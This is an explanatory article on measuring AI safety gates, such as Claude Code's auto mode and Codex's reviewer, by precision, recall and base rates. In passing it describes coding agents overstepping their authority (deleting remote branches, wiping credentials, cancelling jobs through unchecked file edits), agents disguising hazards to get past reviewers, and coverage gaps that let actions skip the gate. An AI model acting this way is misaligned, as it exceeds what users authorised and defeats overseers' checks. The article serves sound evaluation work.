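# Evaluating safety gates for AI systems: precision, recall and counterfactual harm

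## What a safety gate does and how its decisions can be right or wrong

A safety gate is a check that can reject what an AI system proposes before the proposal takes effect. The check may be a trained classifier, a set of rules, a second AI model or a person. The proposal may be a user's prompt, a drafted answer, a command that a software agent is about to run, or a company's plan to release a new model. A gate acts after training, which shapes what the system proposes, and before monitoring, which examines actions that have already happened. It usually returns a yes or no.

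A proposal is a hazard if it should not pass under some stated standard, and harmless otherwise. The gate has to infer which it is from limited evidence, so it can mistakenly let a hazard through or reject a harmless proposal.

### Gates in use

The safety gates that most chatbot users have met are filters on prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one. Assessments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, indicated that Claude Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Small classifiers therefore check requests and outputs for sensitive areas of biology, and when one fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. This counts as a rejection because the request does not take effect as proposed, even though another model handles it. Anthropic launched Fable 5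 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Text that the user never typed can also set off a rejection, since the checks on Opus 5 extend to files, web search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

Other gates check an agent's actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes one for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. Routine work inside the sandbox goes ahead without review. When Codex asks to go outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer agent approves or denies the request.

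That reviewer replaces a person, but human approval prompts are still a common gate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode that requires the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

The largest unit a gate can allow or block is a whole model. Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until its safeguards improved, which it estimated would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Instead, it released the model behind a very broad filter, so the decision to allow or block was made for each query rather than for the whole model. Anthropic did something similar when it later returned the model to service. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* reports a new classifier to counter a bypass that outsiders had found, and also reports that the safeguards block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous.

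### One gate step by step: Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is a good gate to examine closely because Anthropic has published both its design and its rules. The company introduced it on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*) and began to make it the default in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original three-tier design. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, keeps that design but changes some details.

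When the agent wants to act on the developer's computer, Claude Code first compares the action with the user's own rules, which can allow it, forbid it or require an immediate prompt. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as a blanket permission for Python commands, because they would let the most damaging commands bypass the later check. Claude Code also allows read-only actions, such as opening a file or searching text, although it normally prompts the user for the first read outside the working directories.

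Edits to files inside the project come next, and they also pass without a check. Anthropic reasons that routine coding should not wait for a classifier, and that developers can use version control to inspect these edits afterwards. Edits to protected paths, such as the repository's internal records and the shell's start-up files, do not pass automatically.

Nearly every other action goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and edits elsewhere on the disk. (Commands that would delete a critical directory, such as the user's home folder, have their own prompt.) The classifier is a separate language model that runs in two stages, a fast filter and then slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. Its input is the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (the literal commands) and, in the current version, the project's standing instructions from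 a file named CLAUDE.md. Claude Code strips out the agent's prose and tool results.

An agent can write a persuasive justification for a bad action, and the narrow input keeps that justification from influencing the classifier. It also keeps out hostile instructions that enter through tool results, for instance from a web page. However, the classifier loses context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the input does not show whether the agent found the job's name in a query or made it up.

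The classifier then applies written rules in a fixed order, which Anthropic publishes in its configuration guide. Hard-deny rules, such as the one against sending data out of the organisation, block an action even if the user asked for it. Soft-deny rules block destructive actions unless a listed exception or an explicit request allows them. A general request does not count as explicit, so "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent issued a command to delete the remote branches that matched a pattern. Auto mode is meant to block that command, because the user may have meant only local branches and the deletion is irreversible.

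After a denial, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to bypass the block. The user can open a list of recent denials and mark one for retry. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask, so the original design ended the process at that point. In the current design, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working.

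A gate of this design judges only the actions sent to it, and its coverage is the share of proposed actions it judges. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and recorded 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 93 were edits inside the project that never went to the classifier, so coverage was about 63%. In one example, the agent tries to cancel someone else's computing job. The classifier blocks the attempt when the agent uses a shell command, but the attempt goes through unchecked when the agent deletes the job from a file in the project. Ji and colleagues built their tasks around such state files, so the gap may well be smaller in ordinary coding work, but an action can bypass the classifier wherever an edit inside the project can do what a command does.

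### The four outcomes and what to compute from them

Every time a gate makes a decision, it either rejects a hazard, allows a hazard, rejects a harmless proposal or allows a harmless proposal. The running example is an invented gate with full coverage that evaluates 10,000 proposals, of which 185 are hazards.

| | Hazard | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate rejects | 150 | 2,850 | 3,000 |
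| Gate allows | 35 | 6,965 | 7,000 |
| Total | 185 | 9,815 | 10,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of numbers in this table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

| Measure | Question it answers | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | How much of everything does the gate reject? | 3,000 / 10,000 | 30% |
| Base rate | How common are hazards before the gate acts? | 185 / 10,000 | 1.85% |
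| Precision | When the gate rejects something, how often is it a hazard? | 150 / 3,000 | 5% |
| Recall | What share of the hazards does the gate reject? | 150 / 185 | 81% |
| Miss rate | What share of the hazards does it let through? | 35 / 185 | 19% |
| False-alarm rate | What share of harmless proposals does it reject? | 2,850 / 9,815 | 29% |

Precision and recall have the same numerator, the 150 hazards the gate rejected. Precision divides it by the number of proposals the gate rejected, and recall divides it by the total number of hazards, so a gate can have high recall and very low precision, as this one does. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless proposals that the gate rejects, here 29%. It is easily confused with the share of rejected proposals that are harmless, here 95%. Many papers call the false-alarm rate the "false-positive rate" and the miss rate the "false-negative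 rate", as Anthropic does when it reports 0.4% and 17%, respectively, for auto mode.

These measures also differ in how much work they require. An evaluator can read the rejection rate directly from the gate's log. To measure precision, someone has to review the rejected proposals and decide which were hazards. Measuring recall requires labeling the allowed proposals too, which are usually far more numerous and get much less attention.

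The top row of the table can also include operations that were rejected without a judgement. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested language models as reviewers of agents' operations and required one small model to answer in a structured format. It produced no usable decision in 117 to 124 of 160 cases, depending on the run. Each failure stopped the operation, so it looked like a denial in a count of blocked operations. Claude Code's auto mode also refuses an action if no verdict comes back. This default is cautious, but such rejections are evidence of a formatting or connection fault and are little help in assessing the gate's judgement.

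### What counts as one proposal

A gate's rejection rate depends on whether it is calculated over reviewed requests or all actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. The reviewer therefore rejected about 1% of the requests it reviewed, or 0.07% of all actions.

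Counting by session changes the figure again. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a denial, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A gate that rarely denies actions could still produce that figure. If a session has 100 actions and each has an independent 0.1% chance of denial, the chance of at least one denial is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. People's rejection rates also differ by unit. The same announcement reports that Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to permit a single action and 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval.

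Counting errors by user shows which users they affect, which an average over all queries does not. When Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology blocked, a programmer might never have triggered the filter, while a biology teacher would have triggered it constantly.

Designers of a safety gate for agents must decide what counts as a single action. Auto mode treats a chain of shell commands as one action so that a dangerous command cannot hide behind a harmless one. *ZeroGate* (2026), a proposal for governing agents at run time, argues that reviewing every item in an agent's record separately wastes effort, but approving the whole record as one task can hide an extra effect. It proposes separate approval for each distinct effect. For example, approval to deploy a piece of software does not cover notifying a new outside recipient about it.

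### What counts as a hazard

The column headed "Hazard" needs a written standard behind it, and at least three are in use.

One way to judge a gate's decision is by whether the content breaches a policy. Anthropic's biology classifiers follow a set of rules, which the company calls a constitution, that separates permitted content from restricted content. When the company rewrote those rules in the summer of 2026 to exempt benign uses and retrained the classifier on them, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Some rejections that counted as correct under the old rules became false alarms under the new ones.

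A second standard is whether the agent went beyond what the user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) defines an overeager action as one that the prompt authorises neither explicitly nor implicitly, and that either changes the environment or reads from a listed sensitive location. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) turns a similar idea into a procedure. For each change, the judge must name the mandate that covers it or record that none does. A question from the user, however enthusiastic, does not count as a mandate.

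The third is actual damage. In a study of flagged sessions, Anthropic had a model grade the severity of harm from 0, for a reversible action confined to the local workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm across a company. The model separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

These standards can give different results for the same event. An agent that searches for stray credentials and finds none has exceeded its authority but damaged nothing. If a user explicitly orders the deletion of a production database, the agent that deletes it causes damage while staying within its authority. An action can also fail both standards. In one test from *Overeager Coding Agents*, an agent told to tidy a directory deleted every file in it, including the only copy of some production credentials. The test's success check still passed because the unwanted files were gone.

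Jing and colleagues measured how far a gate built for one standard can fall short of another. They kept each operation the same and varied only the permission behind it. A refund, for example, is lawful while a delegation is active and forbidden after the delegation is withdrawn. A filter trained to spot unsafe content allowed all 80 lawful requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, so its recall on unauthorised actions was 10%. The filter may still have applied its own standard correctly, because nothing in the wording of a refund is unsafe. Even a written standard can leave some cases in doubt. Three annotators with security experience, working from the same guideline, agreed unanimously on 186 of 200 cases and had to discuss the other 14.

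The running example uses one such standard to count 185 hazards, and a different standard would move proposals between the columns without any change in the gate's behaviour. Even with the standard fixed, two people can disagree about the gate. An engineer who reads its rejections will find 19 harmless proposals for every hazard and will probably want it switched off. A safety officer who counts the hazards that got through will find 35 out of 185 and want to keep it. The table cannot settle the disagreement because it counts hazards, not injuries. It does not show what the 150 blocked hazards would have done if the gate had let them pass, or how the 2,850 other rejections affected the people who had asked for something harmless, so it cannot show whether the gate is protecting anyone.

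## What a rejection rate can and cannot show

Because the log gives the rejection rate without any labelling, a lot of argument about gates rests on that number alone.

### What goes into the rate

Some rejections fall on hazards and the others fall on harmless proposals. Adding the two parts, each as a share of all proposals, gives an identity:

rejection rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

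In the running example this is 0.0185 × 0.811 + 0.9815 × 0.290, or 0.015 + 0.285, which comes to 0.30.

Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests, with the share of people who test positive in place of the rejection rate. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) points out that the equation has three unknowns, while the data supply only one piece of information. More traffic does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the 30% rejection rate more precise.

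Three very different gates could each reject 3,000 of the 10,000 proposals in the running example: the original gate, one that rejects proposals at random, and one that rejects only harmless proposals.

| Gate | Hazards rejected | Harmless proposals rejected | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 | 2,850 | 81% | 29.0% | 5% |
| Random | about 56 | about 2,944 | 30% | 30.0% | 1.85% |
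| Rejects only harmless proposals | 0 | 3,000 | 0% | 30.6% | 0% |

The last gate is worse than having no gate, since it stops much legitimate work and lets every hazard through. Yet its false-alarm rate is almost the same as the original's. With 185 hazards among 10,000 proposals, the number caught can change the rejection rate by at most 1.85 percentage points.

If someone has measured recall and the false-alarm rate separately, the identity can run backwards:

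base rate = (rejection rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It is undefined for the random gate, whose recall equals its false-alarm rate, because the denominator is then zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that a measurement equally likely to be positive for true cases and for non-cases gives no information about how many cases there are.

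When hazards are rare, small errors in the measured false-alarm rate can also change the estimate greatly. In the running example, the estimator returns the correct 1.85%. If a tester had measured the false-alarm rate as 28% instead of 29%, the estimate would roughly double to 3.8%, and at 30% it would drop to zero. An early survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had the same problem. The test's false-alarm rate was probably about 0.5% but could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%, according to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*. One reanalysis put the share of infected residents between 0% and 2.1%, where 0% would mean that every positive result was a false alarm.

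The same problem affects language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge would mark 30% of answers correct even if none were. Correcting the figure requires the judge's error rates, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates from a calibration set with known labels. For a gate, someone has to label proposals, which reading the log was supposed to avoid.

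### What the rate does establish

The rejection rate becomes more useful once an operator can put a ceiling on the base rate. A gate cannot reject more hazards than there are, so its precision cannot exceed the base rate divided by the rejection rate. In the running example the limit is 1.85% / 30%, or 6.2%. At least 2,815 of the 3,000 rejections are false alarms, however good the gate is. (Bayes' rule gives the exact precision if recall and the false-alarm rate are known as well.)

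Even a rough upper limit on the share of proposals that are hazards can be useful. Suppose the operator is confident only that fewer than one proposal in 20 is a hazard. A gate that rejects 30% of proposals then has a precision below one in six, so more than five in six rejections are mistakes.

The same counting shows that the gate rejected between 2,815 and 3,000 of the 9,815 harmless proposals, so its false-alarm rate is between 28.7% and 30.6%. Recall could still be anything from 0% to 100%. When hazards are rare and the gate rejects a lot, we can therefore estimate the false-alarm rate fairly precisely from the log, but can hardly estimate recall at all.

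A gate that rejects fewer proposals than there are hazards must let some hazards through. Its recall can be no higher than the rejection rate divided by the base rate of hazards. For example, if a gate rejected 1% of the 10,000 proposals, it would stop at most 100 of the 185 hazards, a recall of 54%.

No comparable argument shows that a gate is safe. The rejection count alone could prove that the gate had caught any hazards only if it exceeded 9,815, the number of harmless proposals, which is over 98% of all proposals. It could prove that no hazard got through only if the gate rejected every proposal, which would make the system unusable. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that a published defence against attacks on language models can score almost perfectly on safety by refusing everything. For one family of models they tested, the defence with the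 best safety score also refused most harmless requests.

### Denials in 10% of sessions

Anthropic describes auto mode's denials in about 10% of Gusto's sessions as "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure comes from one Gusto team's own analysis of session transcripts since mid-May 2026, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer profile also on Anthropic's blog.

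Even if no agent at Gusto ever tried anything hazardous, auto mode would deny some actions by mistake. Anthropic reports a 0.4% false-alarm rate, based on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. If each checked action independently carries that risk, the chance of at least one mistaken denial in a session reaches 10% at about 26 checked actions (1 − 0.996²⁶).

A session with 26 checked actions seems fairly ordinary. Claude Code sessions in *TraceDance* (2026), a project that builds tests from records of real agent use, average 52.4 tool calls. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents, more than 45% of tool calls are shell commands, which auto mode generally sends to its classifier. Multiplying the two figures gives about 24 checked actions per session, and at that number 9% of sessions would include a mistaken denial.

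The estimate varies by dataset. *AgentLogs* (2026), which covers mostly GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, has 45.6 tool calls per session, 37.4% of them shell commands. That means about 17 checked actions per session and a mistaken denial in 6.6% of sessions. *TraceLab* (2026) has longer sessions, averaging more than nine user requests with about 11 tool calls each. If 45% of those calls were shell commands, about 16% of sessions would contain a mistaken denial. None of these datasets describes Gusto, but the estimates suggest that false alarms alone could produce a figure close to the 10%.

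This calculation probably overstates how many sessions false alarms would reach, because it assumes that false alarms are independent and that sessions are equally long. A workflow that triggers one false alarm may well trigger another. If false alarms always came in pairs, it would take about 53 checked actions per session for them to reach 10% of sessions. Session lengths also vary a lot. In *TraceLab*, the longest 1% of sessions have at least 137 requests, and a few very long sessions can contain many of the false alarms while short sessions have none.

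The 0.4% false-alarm rate may not apply at Gusto either. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population it is used in, and they advise caution with figures from the manufacturer. Gusto's engineers do different work from Anthropic's, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier, for example by showing it the state of a repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work. If the false-alarm rate at Gusto were 0.1%, false alarms would cause denials in only 2.6% of sessions, assuming 26 checked actions in each. Most of the denials would then need another explanation, most obviously that agents were overstepping their instructions.

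The 10% rejection rate is consistent with a gate that catches mostly real hazards and with one that catches none. The denials may all have been right. Vorwerck quotes Chad Kunsman, a Gusto engineer, who found that his agent had drifted from what he asked for when the classifier stopped it. Kunsman is a satisfied customer quoted on a vendor's blog, which is not a strong source, but his remark is better evidence than the percentage because he looked at what the gate had rejected.

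Rejection rates can vary widely even on tasks known to be harmless. *TACT-Bench* (2026) ran guards on agents that use tools in conversation with a user. One guard blocked at least one call in 2.6% of the benign conversations, where nobody was attempting an attack, and another in 24.7%. Some of those blocks were justified, since an agent can attempt an unauthorised action even when the user means no harm. Still, Gusto's 10% falls between those two rates.

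### Approval rates of 97% and 99%

People also draw the opposite inference, that a gate which rejects very little cannot be checking carefully. Anthropic reasons this way about human reviewers when it says the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts suggests that many users approve them reflexively.

A 97% approval rate does not show that reviewers are careless, though they may well be. A reviewer who made no mistakes would reject prompts at the base rate, which is the share that deserve rejection. If that share were 3%, perfect reviewers would approve 97% of prompts, and so could careless ones who rejected a random 3%. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

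Its other piece of evidence, the 39% rejection rate for plans, shows that users push back on some things. But users can reject a plan because it is clumsy or because they prefer a different library. They may also pay different amounts of attention to plans and commands, and plans they want to change are almost certainly far more common than dangerous commands. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers avoids this problem by planting a dangerous command, so the right answer is known in advance.

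Approval prompts also don't capture all the oversight that people exercise, because a developer who approves everything may still be watching the agent and ready to stop it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with about 5% for new users.

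A low rejection rate is more informative when someone has measured the gate's recall. The rejected hazards alone make up a share of all proposals equal to base rate × recall, and the rejection rate cannot be smaller than that. Rearranging gives a ceiling:

base rate ≤ rejection rate / recall

OpenAI has published both halves for Codex's Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approves 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox. They measured recall on synthetic cases:

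| Test set | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in what the agent reads), three attack categories | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

MonitoringBench counts a success if the reviewer would reject any action in the whole run, so its result is not quite recall on single actions. The 90.3% recall for overeager actions fits the formula better. With 0.9% of requests rejected, that recall means at most about 1% of requests were hazards. The illustrative snapshot of 720 reviewed requests and 7 denials would then contain at most 7.8 hazards, of which the reviewer missed fewer than one on average. Calculating this limit requires a recall figure as well as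 the rejection rate.

How far the ceiling can be trusted depends on whether the recall holds outside the test set. The team used synthetic cases because dangerous ones are too rare in real traffic at OpenAI, and its red-teamers (people and AI systems that deliberately attack the gate) found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. If recall on real hazards were 50%, the ceiling would rise to 1.8%, and at 10% it would be 9%. The ceiling also excludes the 9,280 actions in the snapshot that stayed inside the sandbox, which never went to the reviewer.

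The team measured approval by comparing the reviewer's decisions with "user-approved queries" from March 2026. If the sample held only requests that a person had already approved, it left out the ones people refused, where hazards would presumably be most common. The 0.9% would then be cases in which the reviewer overruled a person. These are false alarms if the person was right, but the team built Auto-review partly because users approve commands they do not understand.

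A low rejection rate is compatible with many hazards if the reviewers are inattentive. For the human reviewers of Claude Code's prompts, a 3% rejection rate means that at most 3.3% of the prompts are hazardous if the reviewers catch nine hazards in ten. If they catch only one in ten, up to 30% could be hazardous.

### When the rate changes

A trend in the rejection rate is also ambiguous, even though it compares a gate with itself, because a change in any of the three unknowns will move the rate. In the running example, the rate would rise from 30% to 31% if the gate stayed the same and the number of hazards doubled to 370, which would be a serious deterioration in what the AI system is proposing. The rate would also rise to 31% if the hazards stayed at 185 and the false-alarm rate went up by one percentage point, which would only make the gate slightly more irritating to use.

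The mix of proposals can change for reasons unrelated to the gate. Meta's *Content actioned* warns about this effect in the company's count of posts and other content it acts against. Moderation often happens after publication, but the arithmetic is the same. If spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link and Meta removes them all, the count rises sharply because the attack was large and easy to detect. The next month, the count may fall sharply even if detection has improved.

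A guard's rejection rate also depends on its blocking threshold. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) applied two blocking rules to the same saved ratings of agents' actions from one guard. Blocking only level 4, the most severe rating, stopped 3.55% of harmless episodes and let 19.63% of attacks succeed. Blocking from level 2 upwards stopped 14.58% of harmless episodes and cut successful attacks to 3.18%.

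Changes in what reaches the gate can have a similar effect. OpenAI advises Codex users who find that too many mundane actions are being reviewed to adjust the sandbox boundary first, for instance with narrow rules that permit particular commands. Suppose such rules removed half of the 720 requests in the snapshot, all harmless and none of them denied. The rejection rate would nearly double, from 1.0% to 1.9%, even though the reviewer made the same 7 denials.

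Agents often retry after a denial, which inflates the rejection count. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions, has 10 denied and retries each of those twice without success, the log shows 30 rejections among 1,020 proposals. The rate is then 2.9% instead of 1%, though the gate blocked only 10 distinct actions. In Codex, even a retry that the user has explicitly approved goes back through Auto-review, which can deny it again and add to the count. A denial can also lead to a safer proposal that passes, which lowers the rate slightly. This happened after 4 of the 7 denials in OpenAI's snapshot.

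A gate's rejection rate can fall because the model behaves better and proposes fewer hazards, or because it has learned to make hazards look routine. Trębacz and colleagues watch for attempts to game the reviewer, and they warn that a model hiding its intentions could produce a request that looks benign.

Anthropic's reported approval rate for permission prompts rose from 93% in its original account of auto mode to 97% in August 2026. Users may have become more careless, or the agent may have become better at staying within its instructions. The mix of users and commands behind the prompts has probably changed too. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The sample has therefore lost some of the least patient users and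 some of the most routine commands, and it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the average.

The fall in Meta's removals after it loosened moderation in January 2025 can be interpreted in more than one way. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of that year, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. Mistaken removals fell by half, and Meta reported that the amount of violating content was largely unchanged in most areas. These figures suggest that the stricter gate had been producing many false alarms. However, Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports increases in violent content and harassment, and Meta had also rewritten its hate speech rules, so some posts that once counted as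 violations no longer did.

Removal counts could not have settled this. Meta also has reviewers label samples of content to estimate prevalence, which is how often rule-breaking content appears on its platforms. Even this estimate can change when the content has not. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appears to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and the company attributes the increase to changes in how it trains its reviewers and organises their work.

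## Why rare hazards make most alarms false

The gate in the running example rejects 29% of harmless proposals, which helps explain why most of its rejections are mistakes. A far more accurate gate can have even lower precision if hazards are rare enough.

Anthropic's figures for auto mode work out to a recall of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% (a later section covers how the company measured them). Suppose a gate with those rates checks a million proposals, of which 100 are hazards. It rejects 83 of the hazards and 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless proposals, or about 4,000. Only 83 of its roughly 4,083 rejections are hazards, so its precision is about 2%.

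### From counts to Bayes' rule

Precision changes greatly with the base rate, even though the gate stays the same:

| Base rate | Hazards per million proposals | Hazards rejected | Harmless proposals rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

The number of hazards caught falls tenfold from each row to the next, while the number of false alarms hardly changes, because almost all the proposals in every row are harmless.

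Dividing the counts by the total number of proposals gives Bayes' rule:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The denominator is the rejection rate, written out as in the previous section.

The rule is simpler with odds, the number of hazards per harmless proposal. A base rate of 0.01% is odds of 1 to 9,999.

odds that a rejected proposal is a hazard = odds before the gate acts × (recall / false-alarm rate)

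The ratio in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the gate is to reject a hazard than a harmless proposal. Here it is 0.83 / 0.004, or about 208, which raises the odds of a hazard from 1:9,999 to about 1:48, the same 2% probability as before. The gate in the running example has a likelihood ratio of only 2.8, which raises the odds from 1:53 to 1:19.

The odds form also shows how low the false-alarm rate has to be. If half of all rejections are to be hazards, the odds after a rejection must be 1 to 1, which requires:

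false-alarm rate = recall × base rate / (1 − base rate)

If hazards make up 0.01% of proposals and a gate catches 83% of them, half of its alarms will be correct only if it flags about 0.008% of harmless proposals, or one in 12,000. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% is 48 times that limit. Better recall would hardly help, since a gate that caught every hazard at the 0.4% rate would still have a precision of only 2.4%.

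### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem in the 1990s with intrusion detection systems, which raise an alarm when activity on a computer or network looks like an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson argued that false alarms were the limiting factor in the performance of these systems. He published a journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, in 2000.

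Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. About 20 records a day are therefore suspicious, a base rate of 0.002%. If a detector flagged all 20 and had a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the share would be 58%. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which sounds low, only about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect recall.

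He concluded that a detector's usefulness depends more on suppressing false alarms than on recognising intrusions, and that the false-alarm rate should be judged against the number of intrusions expected. When he compared published detectors with his requirement, the ones that flag unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some others came close to meeting it, including the best of those that look for known attack patterns, though he cautioned that these test results might not hold in the field.

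The argument depends on assumptions about how often intrusions happen, and Axelsson acknowledged that his probabilities were subjective. He also had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and other plants. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Axelsson illustrated the same arithmetic with a medical test. The test is right for 99% of people with a disease and 99% of people without it, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber all the sick. Axelsson wrote that this result often surprises people, himself included. Failing to account for the base rate in this way is called the base-rate fallacy.

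When hazards are rare, nearly all the proposals that a gate allows will be harmless even if the gate is poor. In the 0.01% row above, 99.998% of the allowed proposals are harmless, but 99.99% of all proposals would have been harmless with no gate.

### Why results from balanced tests do not carry over

Test sets for safety gates usually contain a far higher proportion of hazards than real traffic, because measuring recall with one hazard in 10,000 cases would require an enormous number of cases. The designers of such a test choose its base rate. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) presents a benchmark of 324 actions by agents that operate a computer, of which annotators labelled 128 (40%) unsafe. For 105 of the 324, the researchers had asked a model to come up with an unsafe task and its next step.

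Recall and the false-alarm rate can survive a change in the mix, because each looks at hazards or harmless cases alone. Precision combines the two groups, so it changes with the mix. The same is true of F1, a popular summary score that is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. To convert a test's precision to live traffic, put the live base rate into Bayes' rule, or adjust the odds:

live odds = test odds × (live base odds / test base odds)

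where "test odds" and "live odds" are the odds that a rejected case is a hazard.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, report strong results for a guardrail that watches an agent's whole sequence of actions. On a benchmark called SafetyDrift, it had an F1 of 96.4%, a recall of 96.3% and a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. These figures imply that the test contained roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe sequences. If its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same elsewhere, the results would be:

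| Share of sequences that are unsafe | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| About 50%, as in the test | 96% | 96% |
| 1% | 21% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 5% |

The correction can even reverse which gate has the higher F1. On ASSE-Security, another of the paper's benchmarks, DreamGuard had an F1 of 82.9%, against 59.4% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. DreamGuard caught 77.2% of unsafe sequences with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, while Llama Guard caught 42.7% with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. If only 1% of sequences were unsafe, Llama Guard would have the higher F1, at 33% against 13%, because it produces far fewer false alarms. It would still miss more than half the hazards, so the higher F1 does not make it the better gate.

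This assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate hold steady, which they may not. Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds on SafetyDrift and kept them for the other benchmarks. The false-alarm rate rose from 3.7% to 29.4% on AgentDojo, a set of tasks with planted malicious instructions, and recall fell to 76.9%. With those rates and a 1% base rate, precision would be 2.6% instead of 21%. Axelsson had a related concern about a large evaluation of intrusion detectors, in which detection fell sharply on new kinds of attack but false alarms did not rise. He suspected that the testers had varied the attacks but left the harmless background traffic much the same. Correcting for the base rate is necessary, but it does not correct a false-alarm rate measured on harmless cases that are too easy.

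### Why a good ROC curve can hide poor precision

Lowering a gate's blocking threshold catches more hazards but causes more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with recall on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal. A perfect gate would reach the top left corner, and a gate that blocks at random lies on the diagonal.

Neither axis of the ROC curve, recall or false-alarm rate, depends on the base rate, so the curve looks the same whether hazards make up half the traffic or one proposal in a million. The gate with 83% recall and a 0.4% false-alarm rate sits almost on the left edge of the plot. Joining that point to the two ends of the diagonal gives an area under the curve of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. At a base rate of 0.01%, the gate's precision is only 2%, even though most people would call an area of 0.91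 excellent.

The improvement that matters is also nearly invisible on a ROC curve. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.008% would raise precision from 2% to about 50%, but it would move the gate's point left by less than half a percent of the plot's width. Axelsson cut off the horizontal axis of his ROC curves for intrusion detectors at 5% in one plot and at 0.01% in another so that readers could see the relevant region.

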